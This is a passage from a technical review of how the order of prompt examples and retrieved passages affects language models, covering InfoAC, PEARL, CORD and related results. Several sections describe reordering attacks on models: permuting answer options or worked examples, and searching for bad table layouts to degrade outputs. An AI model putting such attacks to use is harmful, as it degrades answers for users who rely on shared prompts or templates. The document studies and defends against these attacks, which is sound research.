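Xiang and colleagues attribute the difference to the mask, which lets only the last example draw on all the others. They moved one example through the list and compared the final vectors of one of its tokens across positions. The cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction, was typically above 0.90 in the prefix model Flan-T5-XL but fell as low as 0.553 in Llama-7B.

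The two groups of models also differ in their training data and architecture, so this comparison cannot isolate the mask's effect. Ding, Levinboim and colleagues (2023) ran a more controlled experiment in *CausalLM is not optimal for in-context learning*, training models from scratch with the same recipe and changing only the mask. At the largest size, the prefix model scored 39.5% on MMLU and the causal model 30.5%. They did not measure order sensitivity, but their theory suggests how the causal mask could both lower accuracy and make a model sensitive to order.

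The theory concerns a simplified transformer that receives pairs of inputs $x$ and labels $y$ and has to find weights $w$ that predict $y$ as $wx$. With a prefix mask, adding layers brings the model closer to the least-squares solution, which is the same for every order of the examples. With a causal mask, it approaches the result of learning from one example at a time:

$$w_{j+1} = w_j + \frac{(y_{j+1} - w_j x_{j+1})\,x_{j+1}^{\top}}{\lVert x_{j+1}\rVert^2}$$

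Each step changes the weights just enough to fit the newest example exactly, which can undo the fit to earlier ones. Suppose two examples have the same input, $x = 1$, but noisy labels of 2 and 4. Least squares gives $w = 3$ in either order, while the causal result equals whichever label comes last.

Position still has some effect after the causal mask is lifted, because the position encodings remain. *Positional Information Matters for Invariant In-Context Learning* (2023) reports that a transformer with identical encodings at every position came closer to ignoring example order. In *Where to Place the Query?*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many steps and have no causal mask. These models still attended most to the examples next to the query, and moving the query among four fixed examples changed accuracy about as much as replacing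 the examples did.

A causal model can also partly compensate for the mask. *A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) describes some attention heads (separate attention calculations within a layer) that favour later examples and others that cancel this preference. As a result, reordering twelve examples left the average margin between answers unchanged, although individual answers could still change. Fine-tuning a small model for 400 steps on prompts with many examples did not strengthen the cancelling heads.

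### The two loss terms

Replacing the mask in an already trained causal model would require a lot of further training, so Xiang and colleagues kept the mask and tried to reduce its effects. They used low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which freezes the original weights and trains small matrices added to them. Each training batch contained one query and the same ten examples in eight different orders. Training consisted of a single pass through 1,000 batches and usually took less than four hours.

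Neither loss term uses the correct answer to the query. The worked examples in the prompt include their labels as usual, but no loss is computed on labels.

The first term is a contrastive loss, which pulls a vector towards one target and away from another. The target is the vector the same token has when its example comes last. To obtain it, the researchers reverse each order, which moves the first example to last place, and run the reversed prompt through a frozen copy of the original model. Each of the eight prompts in a batch begins with a different example, so the batch provides targets for eight of the ten examples.

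Let $h_{ijo}$ be the trained model's final-layer vector for token $o$ of example $j$ in prompt $i$. Let $r_{jo}$ be its target, and $\tilde h_{ijo}$ a copy of $h_{ijo}$ that training treats as a constant. Leaving out a scaling constant that cancels, the loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}} = -\log \sum_{i,j,o} \frac{e^{\cos(h_{ijo},\, r_{jo})}}{e^{\cos(h_{ijo},\, r_{jo})} + e^{\cos(h_{ijo},\, \tilde h_{ijo})}}$$

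Xiang and colleagues intend the copy to push each vector away from its current value, but it has no such effect in the formula as written. The copy always equals the vector, so their similarity is always 1, the maximum, where the slope is zero. The term therefore only pulls each vector towards its target. As the similarity between vector and target rises from 0.553 to 1, the fraction rises from 0.39 to 0.5.

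They also write that this training lets a token access information from later tokens despite the mask. That cannot be literally true, because an example in first place has the same vector whatever follows it. Training can only move that vector towards a typical last-place value. Results with unfamiliar examples fit this interpretation. Llama-13B's partial correct ratio on SST-5 was 60.0% without InfoAC. With InfoAC, it was 17.6% when the test prompts used examples from the same pool as the training prompts, and 18.8% when they used a different pool.

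The second term is the consistency penalty. Let $h_i$ be the final-layer vector of the last token in prompt $i$, from which the model computes the first token of its answer. With $m = 8$ orders, the penalty is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}} = \sum_{i=1}^{m}\big(1 - \cos(h_i, \bar h)\big), \qquad \bar h = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m} h_i$$

It is zero when all eight vectors point in the same direction. The total loss is $\mathcal{L}_{\text{cl}} + \lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{con}}$, with $\lambda = 1$.

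A penalty on internal vectors doesn't need a fixed set of labels, unlike the penalties on sentence pairs, which compared label probabilities. Similar matching of activations can train models to ignore biasing cues in a prompt. The final layer, which turns vectors into probabilities, stays frozen, so identical vectors give identical answers. But the penalty can be stricter than necessary, because it pushes two vectors together even if they already lead to the same answer. It also directly aligns only the first token of the answer.

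Without a label loss, the model could bring the consistency penalty to zero by giving every query the same vector. The contrastive term does not directly prevent this, since its targets apply only to the examples. Accuracy held up in the experiments, so this collapse did not happen.

### What the consistency term adds

Xiang and colleagues tested the contrastive term alone and then with the consistency term, so the difference between the two results is the effect of the consistency term. The table shows results for QQP, the Quora question pairs that Kumar and Joshi also used. Each cell gives figures for the original model, the model with the contrastive term, and the model with both terms, in that order. The last column is again calculated from the other two.

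| Model | Partial correct ratio (%) | Majority-vote accuracy (%) | Right under all 20 orders (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-7B | 74.9 → 37.1 → 9.5 | 66.5 → 70.2 → 69.7 | 17 → 44 → 63 |
| Llama-13B | 50.1 → 25.5 → 11.7 | 72.0 → 73.5 → 71.8 | 36 → 55 → 63 |
| Vicuna-7B | 68.1 → 38.0 → 4.8 | 68.1 → 68.4 → 67.8 | 22 → 42 → 65 |
| Vicuna-13B | 45.2 → 31.4 → 20.5 | 74.6 → 77.0 → 74.0 | 41 → 53 → 59 |

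For Llama-7B, the contrastive term halved the partial correct ratio, and the consistency term cut it by a further three-quarters. Majority-vote accuracy fell slightly for all four models when the consistency term was added, with the largest drop, 3.0 points, for Vicuna-13B. These figures are averages of three runs whose results varied by around 2 points, so no single drop is strong evidence, but the fall across all four models suggests that the consistency term slightly reduces accuracy.

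The last column still shows a clear benefit. Even for Vicuna-13B, the share of questions answered correctly under all 20 orders rose from 53% to 59%. This matters in practice because users normally send a prompt once, in one order, rather than taking a vote over 20.

Across all five datasets, the contrastive term lowered the partial correct ratio by an average of 19.2 points, and the consistency term lowered it by another 7.9. More than half of the consistency term's average effect came from QQP, where it lowered the ratio by an average of 21 points, compared with 11 on SST-5 and about 2.5 on the other three datasets. Two of those three are arithmetic tasks, whose answers can be several tokens long, so aligning the first token may not have been enough. On the third, a simpler film-review task, the original models were already fairly stable.

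The partial correct ratio has a serious limitation because it covers only cases in which the majority vote is correct. If a model is wrong under 12 of 20 orders and training makes it wrong under all 20, neither the ratio nor majority-vote accuracy changes. Xiang and colleagues also report entropy, which measures how varied the answers are, but only for the same majority-correct cases. None of their measures can therefore show whether training made the model consistently wrong more often.

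The problem is worst on the arithmetic tasks. InfoAC reduced Llama-7B's ratio on decimal rounding from 35.3% to 9.9%. But the ratio gives no information about the problems where the majority vote was wrong, which made up about 79% of the total both before and after training.

### More examples, other tasks and newer models

Xiang and colleagues trained with ten examples per prompt, then tested the same models with 4, 20 and 50. The table shows the partial correct ratio on SST-5.

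| Examples in the prompt | Llama-7B | Llama-7B with InfoAC | Llama-13B | Llama-13B with InfoAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 55.6% | 15.5% | 62.3% | 15.5% |
| 20 | 59.2% | 22.4% | 55.7% | 23.2% |
| 50 | 64.3% | 38.5% | 59.2% | 30.9% |

The benefit carried over to other numbers of examples but shrank as prompts grew longer. With four examples, majority-vote accuracy also improved for all four models, by 4.7 points for Llama-13B and by less for the others. Choosing better examples did not improve stability in the same way. With the ten examples most similar to each query, Llama-7B's ratio was 58.1%, about the same as with random examples, and InfoAC lowered it to 16.2%.

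Other work has found that order matters less as the number of examples grows. *Many-Shot CoT-ICL* (Chung, Liu and colleagues, 2026) confirmed this for classification. But on mathematics and detective stories, with examples that included written-out reasoning, accuracy varied more across five random orders as the number of examples grew. The classification result does not necessarily contradict that of Xiang and colleagues, because overall accuracy can stay steady while individual answers change.

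The growing variation also affected models that reason at length before answering, even though such models are otherwise fairly robust to position. In *On the Position Bias of Large Language Models*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) found that the position of the correct answer option had almost no effect on them, but the study did not reorder worked examples.

Chung and colleagues argue that reasoning examples work like a course of lessons, in which each should lead smoothly to the next. Ordering 64 examples this way improved accuracy on one mathematics task by up to 5.42 points. If order can help in this way, a model trained to ignore it would lose the benefit.

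An outside test of InfoAC on a newer model was less favourable. Chen, Shen and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 13 tasks and tested it on four others in *PEARL*, which introduces a rival method that trains on the worst order. They scored answers by overlap with a reference text. Averaged over all orders, InfoAC scored 1.1 to 1.6 points lower than ordinary fine-tuning. Under the worst order for each input, it scored 1.8 points lower with two examples, but 1.2 points higher with three and 2.4 points higher with four.

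Shuffling the examples during training did about as well as InfoAC. Its worst-order score was 1.0 point above InfoAC's with two examples, 0.2 above with three and 1.2 below with four. The test had only 100 items per task. It was also harder than the original test, in which InfoAC was trained and tested on the same task.

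## Examples in the prompt: training against the worst order

Chen and colleagues (2025) treat order sensitivity as a security problem, because someone can degrade a model's output just by rearranging the examples in a prompt, without adding any suspicious text. Their defence, PEARL, looks for an order that makes each training prompt hard for the model, then trains the model on that order.

### Reordering as an attack

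Some attacks on in-context learning change the wording of a prompt, such as the one in *Adversarial Demonstration Attacks on Large Language Models* (2023), which edits the worked examples. A reordering attack leaves every word intact, so a filter that checks the wording can't detect it.

Zong, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Fool Your (Vision and) Language Model with Embarrassingly Simple Permutations*, attacked multiple-choice questions this way. They tried the orders of the answer options one after another and stopped at the first wrong answer. Worst-order accuracy is therefore the share of questions the model answered correctly in every order. On MMLU, accuracy fell from 52.2% under the ordinary measure to 18.3% under the worst order for Llama-2-13B, and from 64.8% to 40.4% for GPT-3.5 Turbo. A model that guessed at random would almost never be right under all 24 orders, so the comparison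 they stress, that many of their results fall below chance level, is too harsh.

Chen and colleagues applied the idea to worked examples. For test item $i$, let $\mu_i$ be the model's average score over all orders of the examples, and $\omega_i$ its score under the attacker's order. The attack succeeds if the score drops by at least a fraction $\delta$ of the average. Over $N$ items, the attack success rate is

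$$\text{ASR}(\delta) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}\!\left[\frac{\mu_i-\omega_i}{\mu_i}\ge\delta\right]$$

They tested Llama-3-8B on two tasks, one built from conversations and one that asks why something happened in a short story. Each prompt had two to six examples, and the score was ROUGE-L, which measures word overlap with a reference answer. With $\delta$ at 50%, an attack that tried every order succeeded on over 50% of the conversation items and over 80% of the story items. Each task had only 100 items, so the margin of error is 8 to 10 percentage points. A trained network that proposed an order directly nearly matched these rates, so an attacker doesn't need to try all 720 orders of six examples. Both methods used the correct answer.

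Like the agreement rate, the attack success rate does not reveal consistently wrong answers, because their score cannot drop.

The threat also depends on who controls the order of the examples. Chen and colleagues describe the attacker as a malicious user, but users who rearrange their own prompts mostly harm themselves. The threat is more realistic when someone else assembles the prompt, for example through a shared template or a database of examples.

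### Average, divergence and worst case

Training can minimise the average loss over orders, the divergence between the predictions they produce, or the loss on the worst order. The table compares three invented models on one question with two possible labels and three orders. The divergence is the average Jensen-Shannon divergence over the three pairs of orders.

| Model | Probability of the correct label | Label losses | Average loss | Worst loss | Divergence |
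|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.9, 0.9, 0.3 | 0.11, 0.11, 1.20 | 0.47 | 1.20 | 0.137 |
| B | 0.6, 0.6, 0.55 | 0.51, 0.51, 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.60 | 0.001 |
| C | 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 | 1.61, 1.61, 1.61 | 1.61 | 1.61 | 0 |

Model A has the lowest average loss, although it is wrong in the third order. Model B has the lowest worst loss and is right every time. Model C has the lowest divergence because it is consistently wrong. Adding the divergence to the average loss, with a penalty weight of 1, gives totals of 0.61 for A, 0.54 for B and 1.61 for C, so B is also best by this measure.

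The penalty and the worst-order loss still affect training differently. If B's probability in the first order rose from 0.6 to 0.95, the worst loss would stay the same, but the divergence would increase. A strong penalty can therefore hold back the better predictions, while worst-order training does not. Unlike divergence, the worst loss can also guarantee that the model is right in every order. If it is below $\ln 2$, about 0.69, the correct answer always has more than half the probability.

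Researchers call this approach distributionally robust optimisation. They specify a set of data distributions that a model might face and minimise its loss on the worst of them. A common version uses groups within the data, and *FinRegQA-EU* (2026) describes it as greatly improving accuracy on the worst group while slightly reducing average accuracy. *Group Distributionally Robust Optimization-Driven Reinforcement Learning for LLM Reasoning* (2026) groups problems by their current difficulty for the model.

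In PEARL, the distributions differ only in the order of the examples. Chen and colleagues' formal definition applies the same rearrangement, such as moving the last example to the front, to every training prompt. If the examples were already in random order, this would change nothing on average, and the worst case would equal the average case. Their training procedure is stricter because it chooses an order for each prompt separately. Its aim is closer to

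$$\min_\theta\; \mathbb{E}_{(p,x,y)}\Big[\max_{\pi}\,\ell(\theta;\,\pi(p),x,y)\Big]$$

where $p$ is the list of examples, $x$ the query, $y$ the correct answer, $\theta$ the model's weights and $\ell$ the label loss.

### How PEARL trains

Trying every order of every prompt would take too long, so PEARL trains a second, smaller network, the P-Net, to propose hard ones. The two networks take turns:

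1. The P-Net reads the examples, the query and the correct answer. It produces a square table of scores, in which a high score in row $i$, column $j$ favours moving example $j$ to position $i$.
2. The Sinkhorn procedure turns these scores, plus some random noise, into a matrix that is close to a permutation.
3. The matrix rearranges the examples, and the language model computes its label loss on the result.
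4. The P-Net's weights change to make that loss higher. Steps 1 to 4 can run several times.
5. The language model's weights change to make its loss lower on the proposed order.

After training, developers discard the P-Net, so the language model costs no more to run than before.

A permutation matrix has a single 1 in each row and column and zeros elsewhere. It cannot change gradually, so the P-Net could not learn from small changes in the loss. Sinkhorn's procedure provides a smooth substitute. It exponentiates the scores, divides each row by its sum, then each column by its sum, and repeats the two divisions until all rows and columns sum to 1.

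Suppose two examples have scores of 0 and 2 in the first row and 1 and 0 in the second. The first row becomes (0.12, 0.88) after one row step and (0.14, 0.77) after the column step that follows. With more repetitions it settles at (0.18, 0.82), and the second row settles at (0.82, 0.18). This matrix mostly swaps the examples but also blends them. Dividing the scores by a small number, the temperature, reduces the blending. At PEARL's temperature of 0.1, the weight on the swap exceeds 0.999999.

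Without a constraint, the P-Net could raise the loss by blending all the examples into an unreadable average, which no real attacker could do by reordering. PEARL therefore subtracts an entropy term from the P-Net's objective:

$$\min_{\theta}\max_{\phi}\;\big(L_{\text{lm}} - \beta\,\mathcal{H}(\Pi)\big), \qquad \mathcal{H}(\Pi) = -\sum_{i,j}\Pi_{ij}\log\Pi_{ij}$$

Here $\phi$ stands for the P-Net's weights, $\Pi$ is the matrix, $L_{\text{lm}}$ is the language model's loss, and $\beta$ is the strength of the constraint, which Chen and colleagues set to 1. The entropy is 0 for a true permutation, 0.95 for the undivided two-example matrix above, and 1.39 for an even blend.

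### Results with two to five examples

PEARL's main results come from the same experiment as the outside test of InfoAC, in which Chen and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3-8B on 1,950 prompts. They tested on four tasks: the two from the attack experiment, commonsense questions, and judging whether a sentence is grammatical. The table shows ROUGE-L scores averaged over the four tasks. The first number in each cell is the average over orders, and the second is the score under each item's worst order, which the researchers found by trying every order.

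| Training method | 2 examples | 3 examples | 4 examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 57.3 / 49.4 | 57.8 / 38.3 | 59.7 / 30.6 |
| Shuffled augmentation | 57.5 / 48.6 | 56.1 / 39.7 | 57.7 / 31.8 |
| Mean loss over several variants | 53.5 / 44.4 | 55.3 / 39.8 | 56.0 / 32.4 |
| InfoAC | 55.7 / 47.6 | 56.3 / 39.5 | 58.6 / 33.0 |
| PEARL | 62.9 / 56.4 | 63.1 / 46.9 | 63.1 / 39.6 |

PEARL had the highest average and worst-order scores in every column. Its worst-order score was 7 to 9 points higher than with ordinary fine-tuning. But much of this gain came from better answers in general. With two examples, the average rose by 5.6 points and the worst-order score by 7.0.

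The gap between the two scores is a more direct measure of order sensitivity, and on that measure PEARL did about as well as the mean over variants. With four examples, the gap was 29.1 points for ordinary fine-tuning, 25.9 for shuffling, 25.6 for InfoAC, 23.6 for the mean over variants and 23.5 for PEARL. With three examples, the mean over variants had a slightly smaller gap than PEARL. PEARL reduced the gap while raising the average, whereas the other methods lowered the average.

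Chen and colleagues suggest that the average rose because the training loss levelled off within one pass through the data, after which the model learned more from hard orders than from random ones. Training on the hardest of a few random orders, without the P-Net, would be a useful test. None of the methods in the table does this, so the results do not distinguish the benefit of hard orders from any other effect of the P-Net, such as the noise it adds to training.

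PEARL training did not lower best-order scores either. With four examples, the best-order score rose from 82.9 to 84.3. After training, the choice of order could still change the score by about 45 points.

The method also raised the average worst-order score of four other models at every number of examples tested, though Llama-2-7B gained only 0.2 points with two examples. But Gemma-7B's average score on the conversation task fell by 8 to 12 points, depending on the number of examples.

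PEARL's largest improvements came on a toy task in which small models, trained from scratch, had to infer a linear function from examples. With five examples, PEARL reduced the worst-order error from 5.03 to 1.33. But a model that always answered zero would have an average error of 1 on this scale, and the model given ordinary training averaged 1.28. That model had failed to learn the task, so it is a poor baseline.

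### More examples and longer prompts

Chen and colleagues trained the P-Net and the language model on prompts with five examples and at most 512 tokens, then tested Llama-3-8B on prompts with up to 64 examples and 8,000 tokens. They report that worst-order scores, which were low, rose by 24% to 40% in relative terms.

| Examples | Ordinary fine-tuning (average / worst) | PEARL (average / worst) | Worst-order gain |
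|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 61.8 / 21.3 | 66.5 / 29.7 | 8.4 points (39%) |
| 16 | 66.9 / 21.3 | 70.5 / 26.3 | 5.0 points (24%) |
| 32 | 67.4 / 19.3 | 70.0 / 26.4 | 7.1 points (36%) |
| 64 | 68.1 / 20.6 | 70.4 / 28.2 | 7.6 points (37%) |

The benefit carried over to prompts much longer than those in training, and PEARL's average with 16 examples was higher than that of ordinary fine-tuning with 64. Most of the order sensitivity remained, though. At 64 examples, the gap between average and worst order was 42 points, compared with 47.5 for ordinary fine-tuning. On the story questions, the worst-order score rose only from 8.0 with 16 examples to 8.1 with 64.

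Sixty-four examples can be ordered in about $10^{89}$ ways, so these "worst" scores can only be the worst among the orders tried. The true worst score could be lower for both methods.

### What it adds to a consistency penalty, and what it costs

Worst-order training can find orders that random sampling misses. Five examples have 120 possible orders, so a penalty computed on eight random ones would include the single worst order only about 7% of the time. PEARL's loss also depends on the correct answer, so a model cannot lower it by being consistently wrong. However, this means PEARL needs a label for every training prompt, unlike a consistency penalty.

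PEARL has been compared directly with only one consistency method, InfoAC, and the choice of tasks favoured PEARL. InfoAC's penalty aligns only the first token of the answer, but two of the four test tasks require longer answers. On these two tasks, with four examples in the prompt, PEARL's worst-order scores were 31.3 and 23.0, compared with 19.0 and 17.0 for InfoAC. On the grammar task, where a short answer is enough, the scores were almost equal, at 52.0 for PEARL and 51.0 for InfoAC. Chen and colleagues did not test the method used for sentence pairs, which combines a penalty on output probabilities with a label loss, so it is not known whether PEARL would beat it.

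The comparison between average-case and worst-case training is also confounded. Chen and colleagues present the "mean loss over several variants" as the average-case counterpart of PEARL, but the variants differ in their randomly chosen examples as well as in the order of those examples.

PEARL's extra computation comes from training the P-Net, since each update requires running the language model forwards and backwards to find out how the order affects the loss. With one P-Net update per language-model update, a training step takes up to about twice as much computation as in ordinary fine-tuning. A penalty over eight orders takes about eight times as much, because the model has to process all of them. Chen and colleagues trained for 246 steps on one A40 graphics processor, but report neither the training time nor the number of P-Net updates per step.

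### Work from 2026

Dong, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The Power of Order*, extended the attack to tables, whose rows and columns can usually be reordered without changing the facts. Instead of using the P-Net, they searched for a bad layout for each table separately, with 20 gradient steps that took about 10 seconds on one A100 processor. At that speed, searching for each of the 3,900 prompts in PEARL's two training passes would take about 11 hours, which makes a trained proposer attractive.

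Dong and colleagues argue that PEARL's low temperature makes the Sinkhorn procedure numerically unstable, and they use an entropy term to avoid this. But PEARL also has an entropy term, and in its own tests, varying the temperature between 0.03 and 0.3 changed the worst-order score by at most one point. The term does strengthen the attack on tables. On one dataset, the attack lowered Qwen2.5-7B's score from 0.30 to 0.18 without the entropy term and to 0.14 with it. (Gemini 2.5 graded the answers from 0 to 1.) Dong and colleagues propose training on the layouts they find, as PEARL trains on orders, but did not test this.

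They also found an attack that needs no correct answers. It searches for the layout that moves the model's output furthest from its output on the original table, measured by KL divergence. The attack lowered the score of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 0.46 to 0.26, nearly as far as the 0.22 reached by the version with answers. Training against such layouts would combine a consistency penalty with a worst-case search and could use unlabelled data.

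Other work has moved to reinforcement learning, in which a model produces answers and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Chu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Order Fairness*, show a model each question in eight random orders, with a reward $R$ of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. Let $\bar R$ be the average reward over the eight orders and $b$ the average over all questions in the batch. Before rescaling, the training signal for each answer is

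$$A = \alpha(\bar R - b) + (1-\alpha)(R - \bar R)$$

They describe the first part as a reward for stability. With their choice of $\alpha = 0.5$, the two $\bar R$ terms cancel and leave $\tfrac{1}{2}(R-b)$. A correct answer then gets the same credit whether or not the model answered correctly under the other seven orders, so the method optimises average correctness.

The method still worked fairly well. On questions with five retrieved documents, Llama-3.2-3B's accuracy rose from 58.7% with ordinary fine-tuning to 62.5%, and its agreement rate rose from 81.2% to 84.7%. At $\alpha = 0.8$, where stability does count, agreement reached 87.5% but accuracy was only 59.8%. Chu and colleagues report that training took 0.85 GPU-hours, compared with 0.22 for ordinary fine-tuning. They did not compare their method with PEARL, and they leave selecting difficult orders to future work.

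*PLR* (2026) does the opposite of PEARL and searches for orders that work well, which leaves the model as sensitive as before. The experiments on tables suggest why some orders might be worth keeping. A single random reshuffle lowered GPT-4o's score on one dataset from 0.95 to 0.78, even though Dong and colleagues had removed questions that refer to the order of the table. If the original layout were no better than any other, a random one should score about the same on average. People may have arranged the tables to be easier to read, or the model may have seen these public tables during training. Training on the worst layout would push a model to work without that help.

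## Retrieved passages: the penalty against a trusted ranking

Search results are a common example of a list whose order may be worth keeping. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), a search system finds passages related to a user's question, and a language model receives them with the question before it answers. The model can use information that its training data did not contain, such as a company's internal documents or last week's news.

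Many of these systems search in two stages, as Gruber (2026) explains in *Decision Models as Rerankers*. A fast search first returns tens or hundreds of candidate passages. It may use BM25, a standard formula that scores passages by the words they share with the question, or an embedding model, which compares vectors representing their meaning. A slower but usually more accurate reranker then compares the question with all the candidates and sorts them. The language model reads only the top few passages.

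The order of retrieved passages is evidence of their relevance, because it reflects another system's estimate of which are most relevant. But order can also cause errors if a language model gives more weight to some positions than others. A model that gives more weight to the start of its prompt will rely more on the first passage even when the ranking is wrong, and one that gives too little weight to the middle may miss a good passage in fourth place. A consistency penalty depends only on how much the output changes when the passages are reordered, so it discourages both the useful and the harmful responses to order.

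### When ignoring the order costs nothing

Let $X$ be the question, $C$ the retrieved passages without their order, $\Pi$ the order, and $Y$ the correct answer. A model can ignore the order at no cost if

$$P(Y \mid X, C, \Pi) = P(Y \mid X, C)$$

Even an excellent ranking may give a reader who knows the question and the passages no further information about the answer. If one passage states the answer clearly and no other contradicts it, a careful reader does not need to know the order of the passages.

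In *Probabilistic symmetries and invariant neural networks*, Bloem-Reddy and Teh (2019) proved a related result: if all orders of the input are equally likely, the order is irrelevant to the answer exactly when the answer can be written as a function of the unordered items and independent random noise. Search results don't meet this condition, because a good ranker usually puts relevant passages first. It is therefore necessary to check whether the order still helps predict the answer once the contents are known.

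Suppose two passages give different years for the opening of a bridge, 1887 and 1889, and nothing in their contents shows which is right. The ranker puts the correct passage first 80% of the time. A model that uses the order can give the first passage's date a probability of 0.8. It is right 80% of the time, and its average label loss is

$$-0.8\log_2 0.8 - 0.2\log_2 0.2 = 0.722 \text{ bits}$$

A model that ignores the order can do no better than 0.5 for each date. Its accuracy is 50% and its loss is 1 bit, so ignoring the order loses 0.278 bits (0.193 nats) of information. In general, the loss is the conditional mutual information

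$$I(Y;\Pi \mid X, C) = H(Y \mid X, C) - H(Y \mid X, C, \Pi)$$

where each entropy $H$ is the average label loss of the best possible prediction from the information after the bar. The difference is zero exactly when the condition above holds.

When the 1887 passage comes first in this example, the model gives the two dates probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2. Swapping the passages reverses these probabilities, so the Jensen-Shannon divergence is again 0.193 nats. The penalty therefore applies to exactly the information that the model gets from the ranking.

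Suppose training applies the label loss to the ranked order and penalises disagreement with the reversed one. The total loss is lowest when the model gives the first passage's date a probability of 0.8 without a penalty, 0.66 at $\lambda = 1$ and 0.53 at $\lambda = 10$. Even at $\lambda = 10$, the first passage's date is slightly more probable, so a model that always picks the more probable date would still be right 80% of the time. But with such a small margin, an irrelevant detail of the wording could change the answer. If the model samples dates from these probabilities, its accuracy falls from 68% without a penalty to 52% at $\lambda = 10$.

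Shuffled augmentation also weakens the ranking signal. If training uses each pair once in ranked order and once in random order, the correct passage comes first in 80% of the ranked copies and 50% of the shuffled ones. Nothing in the input distinguishes the two kinds of copy, so the model's best estimate of the probability that the first passage is correct is 0.65.

*A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2023) proves a lower limit on the error rate of models that ignore a transformation when it sometimes changes the correct label. If the transformation is reordering, the model must give one answer for all arrangements of the same items. At best, it gives the answer that is correct for the most probable arrangements and is wrong on the others. In one of the paper's examples, two versions of an input occur with probabilities of 0.4 and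 0.3 and have different labels, so the error rate is at least 30%.

### How much models rely on a ranking

The condition concerns what the passages reveal in principle, but a real model may not be able to extract all of it. Gruber's reranking tests provide evidence of this. Gruber gave decision models, which return a probability for each option instead of writing text, a question with up to 100 passages. He asked which passage was most relevant and sorted the passages by probability. The passages were presented in either BM25 search order or random order.

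The table scores the new ranking by nDCG@10, which runs from 0 to 1 and rewards relevant passages near the top of the first ten. SciFact consists of scientific claims on which BM25 works well. BRIGHT Biology has questions that are hard to match by keywords.

| Test set and model | BM25 alone | Passages in BM25 order | Passages shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact, Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 0.679 | 0.787 | 0.657 |
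| SciFact, Perplexity Decider v1.3 | 0.679 | 0.802 | 0.753 |
| SciFact, Gemini Decision 1 | 0.679 | 0.800 | 0.803 |
| BRIGHT Biology, Perplexity Decider v1.2 | 0.181 | 0.332 | 0.332 |
| BRIGHT Biology, Gemini Decision 1 | 0.181 | 0.340 | 0.337 |

Shuffling the passages lowered the score of Perplexity's older model by 0.130 where the original order was good and did not lower it where the order was poor. Gemini did just as well on SciFact without relying on the order, although relying on it looks like a sensible use of evidence. Perplexity's older model did not need the order either, since it scored 0.800 when Gruber asked it about one passage at a time, which hides the order. The passages therefore contained enough information, and the model probably used the ranking because it had difficulty judging 100 passages at once.

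A drop in score after shuffling shows how much a model relies on the order of the passages, not how much information the order adds to their contents. The most extreme case was Drex Max v1.1, which fell from 0.525 to 0.180 on SciFact but scored 0.793 when given one passage at a time. The effect may be smaller in RAG prompts, which usually contain fewer passages. In a pilot with 20 candidates, shuffling changed the SciFact scores of three models by at most 0.016.

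Another of Gruber's experiments comes closer to testing the condition itself. Perplexity's newer model reranked long German documents, cut to either their first 1,024 or their first 8,192 tokens, starting from the same initial ranking. On the three sets where that ranking was good, shuffling it lowered the score by 0.019 to 0.022 with the shorter texts, which left out material that might have made the order redundant. Shuffling made no significant difference with the longer texts.

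Gruber concludes that relying on the order does no harm after a good first-stage search, since the order is mostly right. It becomes risky when the order carries no information, for example when a system combines the results of two searches without ranking them together.

Putting passages in a good reranker's order does not necessarily help a language model answer questions. Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues (2025), in *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?*, gave four models the top five passages from a search in ranked, reversed or random order. With a reranker, Qwen 2.5 7B answered 68.5% of questions correctly in ranked order, 71.3% in reversed order and 71.0% in random order. For Llama 3.3 70B, the figures were 74.3%, 74.4% and 74.6%. None of the arrangements they tested differed significantly from random order.

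They attribute this to good search systems ranking misleading passages highly along with relevant ones. They call a passage distracting if it does not contain the answer but still leads a model to answer instead of declining. More than 60% of questions had at least one highly distracting passage among the top ten results of an embedding search. In a controlled test, adding one such passage to a prompt lowered Qwen's accuracy by about six points on average. Moving the top results to a position that the model favours therefore increases the influence of both relevant and distracting passages.

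These results make it less likely that a typical ranking is too valuable to disturb. But they are averages, so individual answers may change even when accuracy does not. Cuconasu and colleagues also did not train the models to use the ranking, and a trained model might benefit more from it.

### How CORD trains

*CORD* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2025), short for "consistency and rank distillation", tries to reduce order sensitivity without losing the value of a good ranking. It keeps the consistency penalty but limits how far the passages move.

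For each question $x$, training uses the ranked passages $c$ and a reordered copy $c'$. The label loss pushes the model towards the correct answer $\hat y$ for both versions. The consistency penalty compares the model's predictions at each token of the answer:

$$\mathcal{L}_d = \sum_t \mathrm{JS}\big(f_t(c),\, f_t(c')\big), \qquad f_t(c) = p(\,\cdot \mid x, c, \hat y_{<t})$$

Here $\hat y_{<t}$ is the part of the correct answer before token $t$. The model receives these tokens in both versions, so both distributions are over the next token of the same partial answer. The total loss is the label loss plus $\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_d$.

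The sum covers the whole answer, whereas the InfoAC penalty for worked examples aligned only the first token. Lee and colleagues found that using only the first token also worked reasonably well, which they attribute to the shared beginning of the answer. After "Alexander Graham", for example, both versions will probably predict "Bell" wherever the relevant passage is, so later tokens add little to the penalty. They did not test whether this holds for long answers.

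With a full shuffle, the penalty can teach the model to ignore the useful signal in a ranking. CORD therefore also creates a partial shuffle, which keeps the top of the list in order and randomises the lower-ranked share $\alpha$. With ten passages and $\alpha = 0.5$, ranks 1 to 5 stay in place and ranks 6 to 10 can take any of 120 orders, compared with more than 3.6 million orders for a full shuffle. The model can still learn to pay more attention to the top of the list, while the penalty discourages it from reacting to the order of the rest.

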